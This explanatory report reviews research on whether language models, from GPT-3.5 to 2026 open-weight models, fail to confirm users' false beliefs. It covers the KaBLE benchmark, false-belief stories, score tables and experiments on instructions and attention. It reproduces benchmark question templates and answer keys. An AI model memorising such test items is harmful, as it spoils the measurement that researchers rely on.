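# Do language models' failures with false belief and knowledge persist in newer and reasoning models?

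## Belief, knowledge and what it means for a failure to persist

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and to others. People use it to guess where a friend will look for her keys, or to notice that a colleague has not heard the news. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need a similar ability because much of what users write to them concerns what somebody thinks or knows. Researchers have tested models for it, with many of the tests taken from child psychology, and the models of 2023 and 2024 made some strange mistakes. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year. Writing as a user, they said they believed that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, and then asked whether they believed it. The model answered that this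 was undeterminable.

Whether newer models still make such mistakes depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as the same mistake. Addressing both requires a few concepts from philosophy and psychology.

### Belief and knowledge

If a pharmacy closed an hour ago, the sentence "Ana believes that the pharmacy is open" can still be true, because people can believe false things. But "Ana knows that the pharmacy is open" cannot be true, however sure Ana feels, because the pharmacy is closed. Linguists call "know" a factive verb because the clause after it has to be true for someone to know it. "Believe" and "think" are not factive.

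The part after "that" is the claim, or p for short. Suzgun and colleagues set out the difference in the notation of epistemic logic, where K p stands for "Ana knows that p" and B p for "Ana believes that p". Two rules hold for knowledge:

- K p → p (if Ana knows that p, then p is true)
- K p → B p (if Ana knows that p, then she believes it)

A person can believe p (B p) without p being true. If a speaker we trust says that Ana knows the pharmacy is open, we can conclude that it is open, but if the speaker says only that she believes it is open, we can't be certain.

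Knowledge requires more than true belief. Ichikawa and Steup (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, describe a man who is confident, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but it was a lucky guess, not knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about what separates knowledge from true belief. Tests of language models mostly set that question aside and rely on the much less controversial rule that only true things can be known.

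People say things like "I knew Clinton would win" about an election she lost. In 2010 the philosopher Allan Hazlett argued from such sentences that "know" is not factive, but most epistemologists treat them as exaggeration. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the loose reading depends on the past tense or a surrounding story, and that their test sentences have neither. Their argument seems fair for a bare sentence in the present tense. It would be less safe to apply it to a real conversation, where "I know he's cheating on me" may express only a strong suspicion.

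Because belief does not require truth, a question about a belief and a question about the claim inside it can have different answers. Answering "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" requires checking the facts, but the right answer to "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is yes even if p is absurd. Questions of the second kind test belief confirmation, and they make up part of KaBLE, a test set built by Suzgun and colleagues. Some are about the user's own beliefs, as in that example, and others are about a third person's, as in "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?" Logically the two are the same question. If a model answers correctly about Mary but not about the user, it can't have a general difficulty with the word "believe", so something about the user being the believer must matter.

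### The Sally-Anne story and its control

In belief confirmation, the prompt states the belief. A harder kind of test requires the model to work it out from events. For example, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The model must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

In the standard false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Sally will look in the basket when she returns, because she did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original version of the task in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the version with Sally and Anne two years later. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) also describes a variant with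 unexpected contents, in which a character sees a closed container with a misleading label and, having never looked inside, believes the label. Very young children consistently fail the Sally-Anne task by pointing to the box, where the marble really is.

The true-belief control is the same story, except that Sally watches Anne move the marble and so will look in the box. Anyone who ignores Sally and reports where the marble is will pass this control. As *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes, someone could also pass the false-belief story by presuming that the character will get things wrong. Each shortcut fails on the other story, so using the two stories together exposes both.

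| Rule for answering | False-belief story (right answer: basket) | True-belief control (right answer: box) |
|---|---|---|
| Say where the marble is | Box: wrong | Box: right |
| Presume that Sally is mistaken | Basket: right | Basket: wrong |
| Say where Sally last saw the marble | Basket: right | Box: right |

Only the third rule involves Sally's point of view, and one story isn't enough to distinguish it from both of the others. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in its scoring. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers credit a model with the false-belief version only if it also passed the true-belief version, because a model that had failed to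 register the swap would still give the right answer when Noor didn't see it.

A model might also take a shortcut based on wording, such as choosing whichever container the story mentions first or last. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses stories that rule this out. Each of its 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which vary whether the character is present for the move, which container is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence is about what the character thinks or where the character looks. All 192 passages mention each container exactly twice.

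Passing both stories still leaves some doubt about whether a model is tracking what Sally believes. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe a rule that some psychologists attribute to young children, which is that someone who sees a thing knows about it and acts correctly, while someone who doesn't see it acts incorrectly. With only two containers, acting incorrectly means looking in the basket, so the rule gives the right answer when Sally is absent, without any notion of what she believes. It also gives the right answer when she stays and watches. It fails when Sally watches the move, goes out for a moment and returns, because she can't see into the closed box and the rule then predicts a mistake. How much a pass on both stories shows therefore depends on which true-belief control the study used.

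### Orders of belief

"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it concerns one mental state, Sally's. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order because it concerns Anne's belief about Sally's belief. The mental state of whoever is answering isn't counted. In the plain story, the answer to both questions is the basket, so a model could ignore Anne and still be right. In a good second-order story, the two questions have different answers. For example, suppose Sally sees the move through the window and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will now look in the box, but Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket.

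Typically developing children pass first-order tasks at three or four and second-order tasks at about six, according to *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*. Tests for adults and language models go to higher orders. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a test that reaches the fifth order and includes factual questions about the same story. The factual questions are included because, with so many characters, a wrong answer may come from losing track of the story rather than from trouble with nested beliefs.

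### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, meaning its working in ordinary language, before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct results. Older models could produce such working if the prompt said "let's think step by step", but they had not been trained specifically to do it well. Reasoning effort is a setting, typically running from low to high, that controls how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers. Raising it gives the model more computation for the reply without changing the trained model, so a reasoning model's score applies to the particular setting used. Some models also let the user switch the thinking off. This allows the cleanest comparison, between the same model's answers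 to the same story with and without a chain of thought, but de Haan and colleagues could do this with only one of the reasoning models they tested, Anthropic's Claude. Without that switch, a newer model's better score could come from its thinking or from anything else that changed between releases.

### Two ways of keeping score

Much of the evidence comes as one of two numbers. The true-false gap is a model's accuracy when the claim is true minus its accuracy when the claim is false, in percentage points. For an imaginary model on belief confirmation:

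- It answers correctly for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones.
- Its true-false gap is 95 − 60 = 35 points.

The right answer is yes in both cases, so a gap of this kind means the truth of the claim is affecting an answer it should not affect. A model that answered "no" to every such question would have a gap of zero but no correct answers, so interpreting the gap requires both accuracies.

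The all-correct score is the share of scenarios in which a model answers every related question correctly. Suppose a test has ten scenarios with six questions each:

- A model gets 54 of the 60 questions right, an ordinary accuracy of 90%.
- Its six errors fall in six different scenarios, so its all-correct score is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

If all six errors had fallen in one scenario, the all-correct score would also have been 90%. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) use this kind of score in *FANTOM*, which tests whether models can track who knows what in a conversation that people leave and rejoin. They ask six types of question about the same piece of information, and the answers all depend on who is aware of it. They reason that a model never had a coherent picture of the scene if it can say what an absent speaker believes but then lists her among the people who heard the news. Gandhi and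 colleagues' rule for Noor is the same idea with two questions.

A small gain in accuracy on single questions can produce a much larger gain in the all-correct score. If errors occur at random, a model with 90% accuracy gets all six questions right about 53% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy does so about 89% of the time. An eight-point improvement on single questions therefore raises the all-correct score by about 35 points, so two papers can report the same progress and give readers quite different impressions of it.

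### Four things that can happen to a failure

Suppose an older model does well on true-belief controls but badly on false-belief stories because it tends to report where the marble actually is. Researchers then run the same test on its successor. These invented figures show four possible results.

| | False-belief stories | True-belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 95% |
| Newer model: the failure disappears | 97% | 97% |
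| Newer model: the failure shrinks | 70% | 95% |
| Newer model: the failure stays | 42% | 96% |
| Newer model: the opposite error replaces it | 95% | 45% |

Whether a failure seems to have disappeared or only shrunk depends on how thoroughly models are tested. A model may make no errors on a familiar story but many when one detail is changed, in which case the failure remains on less familiar stories. It also depends on the measure. A failure that has nearly disappeared by per-question accuracy can still look substantial by the all-correct score, which falls steeply with even a few errors.

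The last row is the easiest to miss. A researcher who ran only the false-belief stories would see a rise from 40% to 95% and conclude that the problem was solved. Averaging over both kinds of story would show little change, from 67.5% to 70%, even though the older model ignores what Sally missed and the newer one assumes that she always misses something. A similar reversal could occur in belief confirmation. A model that used to deny that a user held a false belief might come to accept whatever the user believes, and then answer "yes" when the user asks whether the claim is true.

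Children go through something similar. Schidelko and Rakoczy describe a U-shaped curve in which children under four tend to pass the true-belief task and fail the false-belief one, children from about four do the reverse, and children pass both reliably only at around eight to ten. One explanation is that the middle group has no concept of belief yet and relies on the rule about seeing and acting correctly. Schidelko and Rakoczy favour the explanation that these children understand belief but are confused by the question. Everyone has just watched Sally see the marble move, so the children suspect a catch when an adult asks where she will look. In their experiment with 165 children aged four to seven, the true-belief failures disappeared when the task was changed to make the question less odd, even in conditions where the seeing rule predicts failure.

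That result is about children, and a language model may fail a control for a different reason. Still, it suggests that a reversed error doesn't always mean an ability is missing. The wording of a question alone can also change the answer. Trott and colleagues found that people and language models are both more likely to attribute a false belief when a sentence says what a character "thinks" than when it says where the character looks.

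Results differ across tests of belief and knowledge, and a failure that has disappeared on one test may remain on another. So older and newer models need to be compared separately for each kind of failure.

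## Acknowledging a user's false belief, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek R1

Models released up to early 2025 often failed belief confirmation tests when the belief was false, and they did much worse when the believer was the user than when it was a third person, such as Mary. They failed even though this seems to be the easiest test in the field, with no story to follow and nothing to infer. Most of the evidence comes from KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), the test set introduced above.

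### How KaBLE works

Suzgun and colleagues started with 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, on ten subjects, including history, literature, mathematics and medicine. They took the true sentences from sources such as Britannica and NASA (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*) and wrote the false ones by changing key details. In one false sentence, the First Crusade sets out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule.

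The two halves match closely in topic and wording, so a difference in scores between them most likely comes from whether the claim is true. But hardly anyone believes an altered fact such as Buddhist rule over medieval Jerusalem, while many people believe the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, and a model's training data will include many texts repeating it. Scores on altered facts may therefore differ somewhat from scores on popular myths.

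The researchers put each sentence into 13 question templates, which gives 13,000 questions.

| Question | Accepted answer if p is true | Accepted answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or Undeterminable |
| p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or Undeterminable |
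| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or Undeterminable | Yes or Undeterminable |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? (and the same for Mary) | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p. Mary does not. Does James believe that p? (and the same with the names swapped) | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
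| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | Yes or Undeterminable | None fixed |

"None fixed" in the table means that the researchers didn't set a correct answer for false claims. Most of these questions involve somebody knowing something false, which is impossible, so they belong in the later discussion of "know".

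The model chooses between (A) Yes, (B) No and (C) Undeterminable. It can write some text first, but it must end with a set phrase and a letter. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely word. A KaBLE score therefore measures a model's most likely answer, and someone using the same model at an ordinary temperature setting might sometimes get a different one.

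Suppose a user writes, "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" The three options work out like this:

- "Yes" is correct. The model can add that the belief is a myth, because only the chosen option counts.
- "No" is wrong. It amounts to telling users that they don't believe what they have just said they believe.
- "Undeterminable" is also wrong, though it is easier to defend. People do sometimes lie about their beliefs or misjudge them.

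The defence of "Undeterminable" would be more convincing if models gave that answer equally for true and false claims. Someone can also lie about believing a true claim, so the same reasoning should apply there. The models with published scores mostly don't answer this way when the claim is true, as the results below show.

Another objection is that a good assistant should correct falsehoods. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, responds in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* that correction is fine, but the model should first register what the speaker believes and then check the fact. KaBLE's scoring allows this, so a model can get full marks without endorsing a myth or keeping quiet about it.

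The test question is also unnatural, since people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they have it. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives a more natural case in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user mentions believing that we use 10% of our brains, then asks ChatGPT what fraction they believe we use. Zou says the model explains that the idea is a myth and asks for more context instead of giving the figure. This is an anecdote about an unspecified version of ChatGPT, but it suggests that the error isn't due only to the multiple-choice format.

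Another weakness of the format is that "Yes" is always the correct answer in belief confirmation and always the first option, so a model that tends to choose the first option would get an undeservedly high score. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, checked for this in ten models by moving "Yes" to second and third place. Some scores changed noticeably. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, confirmed 79% of false beliefs when "Yes" came first and 60% when it came second. But every model still did better on true claims than on false ones in all three positions.

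### Fifteen models in October 2024

The first version of Suzgun and colleagues' study, an October 2024 preprint, covered 15 models. These are the belief-confirmation results for five of them, in order of release date.

| Model | True claims | False claims | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 51.0% | 43.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 22.0% | 71.4 points |
| Llama-3 70B | 96.0% | 83.2% | 12.8 points |
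| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 64.4% | 33.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 69.0% | 30.0 points |

All five models confirmed more than 93% of true beliefs, so they could understand the question and follow the format, but they made errors when the user's belief was false.

Progress within OpenAI's GPT family was not steady. GPT-3.5 confirmed 51% of false beliefs. GPT-4 confirmed only 22%, even though it was a much stronger model in most respects, and GPT-4o then confirmed 64.4%. With 500 false claims per model, chance accounts for only about four points either way, so the fall and the recovery are both real. Because the two changes go in opposite directions, neither is enough to establish a trend.

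GPT-3.5's score may also overstate its ability to acknowledge false beliefs. When Suzgun and colleagues asked it directly whether claims were true, it recognised fewer than half of the false ones. A model is presumably less likely to dispute a claim it doesn't recognise as false, so GPT-3.5 may have answered some questions correctly because it missed the error.

Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run, has the best result in the table. It came out shortly before GPT-4o and beat it by almost 19 points on false claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o is under five points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

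### The 2025 study and its dividing line

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covered 24 models. The added models included three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek), along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers classed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all later models as newer, and all earlier models as older.

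| Belief confirmation | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| First person, false claims | 52.5% | 62.6% |
| First person, true-false gap | 38.6 points | 34.3 points |
| Third person, false claims | 79% | 95% |
| Third person, true-false gap | 15.5 points | 1.6 points |

The gaps come from Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), which words the first-person result differently. It describes newer models as "34.3% less likely" to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. Read literally, that is a relative drop, so a model that confirmed 90% of true beliefs would confirm about 59% of false ones. If the figure means percentage points, the same model would confirm about 56%.

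The other published averages suggest that the gaps for newer and older models (34.3 and 38.6) are in percentage points. For older and newer models together, Suzgun and colleagues report averages of 92.1% for true first-person beliefs and 54.4% for false ones. The difference is 37.7 points, which falls between the two groups' gaps, as an average over both should. The relative drop is about 41%, which is larger than either group's figure. The table therefore lists all four gaps in points.

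Adding each gap to the score on false claims gives the score on true ones, which in the first person rose from about 91% for older models to about 97% for newer ones. Newer models gained ten points on false beliefs and nearly six on true beliefs, so the gap narrowed by only 4.3 points. Much of the progress was a general improvement at answering the question, while the particular trouble with false claims changed less.

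The problem nearly disappeared for beliefs stated in the third person. Newer models confirmed 95% of Mary's and James's false beliefs and just under 97% of their true ones. The truth of the claim still greatly affected answers in the first person, where newer models failed to confirm more than a third of users' false beliefs.

The questions about Mary's beliefs and the user's beliefs use the same claims, answer options and verb. Changing "Mary believes" to "I believe" lowered accuracy on false claims by 32 points for newer models and about 26 points for older ones. The gap grew slightly because newer models improved more on Mary's beliefs than on the user's.

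The May 2024 cutoff is a rough way to compare older and newer models, though. The two groups contain different mixes of companies and model sizes, so a change in the average may partly reflect which models the researchers included. Llama-3 70B, one of the older models, scored 83.2%, far above the newer models' average of 62.6%. The newer group also spans less than a year, and its latest models date from early 2025. When the article came out that November, Stanford quoted Zou as saying that the problem remained "even in the most recent ones", which can only mean the most recent models the team had tested.

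### Checking facts got better at the same time

KaBLE's simplest question, "Is it true that p?", tests whether models can tell true sentences from false ones. Older models accepted 84.8% of the true claims and rejected 71.5% of the false ones, according to Nature Asia. Newer models accepted 91.1% and rejected 91.5%. On average, then, newer models were no longer worse at judging false claims than true ones, and some were better. Dolan reports that o1 scored 94.4% on true claims and 98.2% on false ones.

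Dolan suggests that efforts to stop models making things up may have overcorrected, but the scoring could also explain o1's pattern. KaBLE accepts only "Yes" for a true claim, but either "No" or "Undeterminable" for a false one, so a model answering at random would get 33% on true claims and 67% on false ones. A model that says "Undeterminable" whenever it is unsure will lose marks on true claims and gain them on false ones. That habit could easily produce o1's four-point difference, even if o1 is no more inclined to doubt true claims than false ones.

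The same generous rule applied to older models, so it can't explain away a rise as large as the one from 71.5% to 91.5%. By 2025 a typical model could recognise nearly all of KaBLE's false sentences as false. It could also report that Mary believed them, but it couldn't reliably report that the user did. This rules out ignorance of the facts as the main explanation.

### From 14% to 94% among the newer models

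Newer models confirmed an average of 62.6% of users' false beliefs, but the rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek R1 confirmed 14.4% of false beliefs and over 90% of true ones. Llama 3.3 70B, released a few weeks earlier, confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs.

R1 acknowledged the belief of 72 out of 500 users with a false belief, or about 14%, which is worse than the roughly 33% expected from guessing. A general breakdown can't explain this, because R1 did well when the claims were true. R1 was among the best models at mathematics when it appeared, and writing out a long chain of thought evidently did not prevent this mistake. But the score alone can't show that the long thinking caused it. That would require comparing results with and without the thinking, which the later section on reasoning training covers.

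R1's extremely low score also pulls down the average for newer models. If ten of the 24 models counted as newer, leaving out R1 would raise the group's score on first-person false beliefs from 62.6% to about 68%. The failure would look a little smaller but would still be large.

Some commentary overlooked this range. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that all the models failed systematically on false first-person beliefs, with drastic drops in accuracy. Zou likewise told Dolan that models consistently failed across the 24 tested. That describes GPT-4o and R1 fairly, but Llama 3.3 70B answered about 19 in 20 of the false-belief questions correctly, though it was neither the newest model in the study nor, by most measures, the most capable.

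However, Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when KaBLE added one word to the question, making it "Do I *really* believe that p?" The drop is more serious than it looks because the researchers score this version more leniently. They accept "Undeterminable" as well as "Yes", since "Do I really believe that?" can express doubt. The only other option is "No", so in more than a third of cases the model apparently told users that they did not really believe what they had said they believed.

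Dolan suggests that drops like this one may mean models rely on superficial patterns and don't understand the concepts, but the evidence doesn't settle that. Adding "really" changes how the question comes across, and a person might take "do I really believe this?" as an invitation to talk the speaker out of the belief. Odd questions also seem to confuse children in true-belief tasks. Still, "No" is a strange answer however one interprets the question. Either way, a score of 94.2% on one wording does not show that a model will acknowledge false beliefs when users word the question differently.

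### Later models

A search in December 2026 found no KaBLE results for newer closed models (OpenAI's from GPT-5 onward, Anthropic's from Claude 4 onward and Google's from Gemini 3 onward), though some may exist. The published evidence found so far doesn't show whether the models most people now use still fail to acknowledge users' false beliefs.

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim put KaBLE's first-person questions to ten open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. The last column gives accuracy on a different question, "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", averaged over true and false claims.

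| Model | Confirms true beliefs | Confirms false beliefs | True-false gap | Judges whether the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 16 points | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 35 points | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 7 points | 90.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 17 points | 62.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 8 points | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 3 points | 81.4% |
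| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 57 points | 79.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 57 points | 85.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 14 points | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 61 points | 89.6% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its 93% here is close to the 94.2% that Suzgun and colleagues found, so the test seems to give consistent results when different researchers run it.

Within each family, larger models do better. The apparent exception is Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the largest Qwen model in the table, which scored much like the small models, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one word. Llama 3.2 3B has a modest gap of 16 points because it confirmed fewer than half of even the true beliefs.

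Release date matters much less. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 came out in 2026, a year after Google's Gemma 3, but three of its four models acknowledged only about a third of users' false beliefs, while Gemma 3 12B acknowledged 91%. On this evidence, the failure has almost disappeared from some model families but is as large as ever in others. The Qwen models can reason at length, but Nguyen and Salim limited every reply to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would do after long reasoning.

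A model that scores high on belief confirmation could still make the opposite error of accepting whatever the user believes as true. The last column, which shows how accurately each model judged whether claims were true, helps check for this. Llama 3.3 70B passes comfortably, with over 90% on both tasks. The result for Gemma 3 27B is less clear, because it confirmed nearly all beliefs but misjudged almost one claim in five. Its score is an average over true and false claims, so it doesn't show whether the model accepted too many false claims or rejected too many true ones.

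Qwen 3.5 9B judged whether claims were true more accurately than Gemma 3 27B (85.3% against 81.4%), but it confirmed that the user held a false belief only 35% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemma. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B shows the same pattern more strongly. The Qwen models seem to have checked the facts even when the user had asked about something else.

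## Why models check the fact instead of confirming the belief

A model that answers "no" when a user asks "Do I believe that p?" may be unable to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Or it may be able to distinguish them but answer whether p is true instead, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. Both problems produce the same wrong answer, but a clearer instruction could fix task confusion and would do little for a model that can't make the distinction.

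Newer models' success with Mary's and James's false beliefs is evidence that they can recognize a false belief, but this ability might not extend to the user's beliefs. Nguyen and Salim ran a better test on their ten open-weight models by changing the first-person question and seeing how the errors changed.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim took KaBLE's question "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Some of these state a belief ("think", "suppose", "am certain") or a level of confidence, such as "am 80% confident". Others give a source ("vaguely remember", "was told", "read online") or express disbelief or doubt. The right answer is always "yes". These are average accuracies over the ten models for four of the expressions:

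| Expression | True claims | False claims | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | +49.8 points |
| believe | 89.2% | 61.7% | +27.5 points |
| am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | +22.0 points |
| seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | −14.7 points |

The original test used only the verb "believe", whose gap of about 28 points is in the middle of a wide range. "Am certain" is near the top, at +49.

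With "seriously doubt", the gap is negative, meaning that models did better on false claims than on true ones. If a user doubts a false claim, a model that answers "Is p true?" instead of the question it was given will wrongly say "no", while a model that answers "Is the user right?" will correctly say "yes". If the claim is true, the first model will be correct and the second will be wrong. The negative gap therefore suggests that models at least sometimes judge whether the user is right. With "believe", both questions have the same answer, so KaBLE's original wording can't distinguish them.

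The figure for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret because "remember", like "know", is usually factive. Nobody can remember that the First Crusade was fought against Buddhist rule, because it wasn't. That makes "no" easier to defend with this verb than with "believe", though Nguyen and Salim count it as an error. A smaller problem with "am certain" is that their published template inserts each expression unchanged, so the question appears to read "Do I am certain that p?" The bad grammar might make a model more likely to judge the claim instead. For both reasons, the exact ranking of the expressions is less reliable than the finding that wording matters a lot.

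The confidence levels give a cleaner comparison because only a number changes. The five largest models answered at least 73% of questions correctly at every level from 0% to 80% confidence, and usually more than 90%, whether the claim was true or false. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than five points. One possible explanation is that a user who is 100% confident of a falsehood may seem in more need of correction than one who is 80% confident and has allowed for being wrong. Whatever the cause, it's hard to see why an inability to represent beliefs would appear only when a user's confidence reached 100%.

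### What models write before answering

Nguyen and Salim used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to sort 9,000 of the models' chains of thought by their main strategy. They also sorted 200 by hand and gave the same label as DeepSeek 82.5% of the time.

In about 43% of the chains of thought, the model checked whether the claim was true. In 29% it worked through the logic or grammar of the sentence, and in 17% it noted that the question repeated what the user had said. In one example of fact-checking, a user supposed that the First Crusade was meant to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B misstated the question, writing, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then accurately corrected the religion and the name of the pope, and answered "no".

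When the claim was false, answers were correct 25.1% of the time if the chain of thought included fact-checking and 75.8% of the time if it didn't. The difference was smaller for true claims.

This is only a correlation, and it could arise even if fact-checking did no harm. A blatant falsehood might make a model more likely to check the claim and, separately, more likely to answer "no". If some of the ten models check facts more often and also fail more often for an unrelated reason, pooling all the answers will make checking look harmful. A model might also have already settled on "no" and written the fact-check as a justification.

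### Telling models to check, or not to

To test the cause, Nguyen and Salim added one sentence after the question. In one version it told the model that its job was not fact-checking but answering the question about the user's stated belief. Another version told the model to check the facts before answering that question, and a third said that it could check or not. The claims and models stayed the same, so the added sentence must explain any consistent difference in the results. This table gives accuracy on false claims:

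| Expression | No added sentence | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

For the four positive belief verbs, telling models not to fact-check raised accuracy from 48.3% to 80.7%, and requiring them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. Accuracy moved in the same directions in every row. A one-sentence instruction is unlikely to give a model an ability it lacks, so most of these models could evidently already confirm false beliefs.

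Some of the weakest models improved most. With "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from confirming 33% of false beliefs to 96%, and Qwen 3.5 4B went from 28% to 90%. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, only reached 66%, up from 25%. It also confirmed fewer than half of true beliefs without the instruction, so it may also lack the ability.

Reminding models what the question was about seems to explain only part of the sentence's effect. Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on the positive belief verbs by 32.4 points, while permitting it raised accuracy by 8.5 points. All three versions of the sentence mention the user's stated belief, so the 8.5-point gain is a rough estimate of the reminder's effect.

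A more serious worry is that "yes" is always the right answer, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise their scores. The gains remained when Nguyen and Salim reordered the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for saying "yes". Questions whose right answer is "no" would settle this, and the researchers suggest one for future work: "I believe X. Do I not believe X?"

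Forbidding fact-checking reduced the gap for the positive belief verbs from 38 points to about 14, but did not remove it. Accuracy on true claims rose too, to 94.5%. Task confusion therefore seems to explain most of the failure for these verbs. The rest could be a limit on ability, or models may have kept checking facts despite the instruction.

An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and found a similar effect. A "do not fact-check" instruction raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. This version comes from the same project, so it adds little independent support.

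### Turning down attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words as they produce each new one. Attention gives each earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to one. They measured how much of this weight the claim received when the model was about to begin its answer.

In all ten models, false claims got a larger share of the attention on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. In nine of them, the difference was too large to put down to chance. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, the claim got 7.1% of the attention before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. Longer claims tend to get more attention, but the difference remained in the same nine models after the researchers adjusted for length.

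This is again a correlation, so they intervened on the attention itself:

1. The model reads the prompt normally, so it still takes in what the claim says.
2. While it writes its answer, the researchers subtract a constant from the scores that determine how much attention each word of the claim gets. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so subtracting 2 cuts a word's weight to about 14% of its previous value, before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one.
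3. They try four constants on a small set of questions and keep the one that gives the best accuracy.
4. They measure belief confirmation on 450 true and 450 false claims that they did not use in step 3.
5. They repeat the measurement with "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", where the model should attend to the claim. If the intervention only made the model say "yes" more often, its accuracy on false claims would drop sharply here.

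In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention raised accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. So the improvement in this model can't come mainly from a bias towards answering "yes", and attention to the claim does cause some of the errors.

Turning down attention during the answer had almost no effect on the other models. Qwen 3.5 9B gained about one point averaged over true and false claims, which is within the margin of error. Seven others changed by no more than about a point, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse. Llama 3.3 70B and the two larger Gemma models had little room to improve because they already scored about 95% or more, but Qwen 3.5 4B and 35B-A3B started at 58% and 65% and still didn't benefit. Nguyen and Salim did not establish why. One possibility is that these models already represent the claim as false while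 processing the prompt, so changing attention during the answer would come too late.

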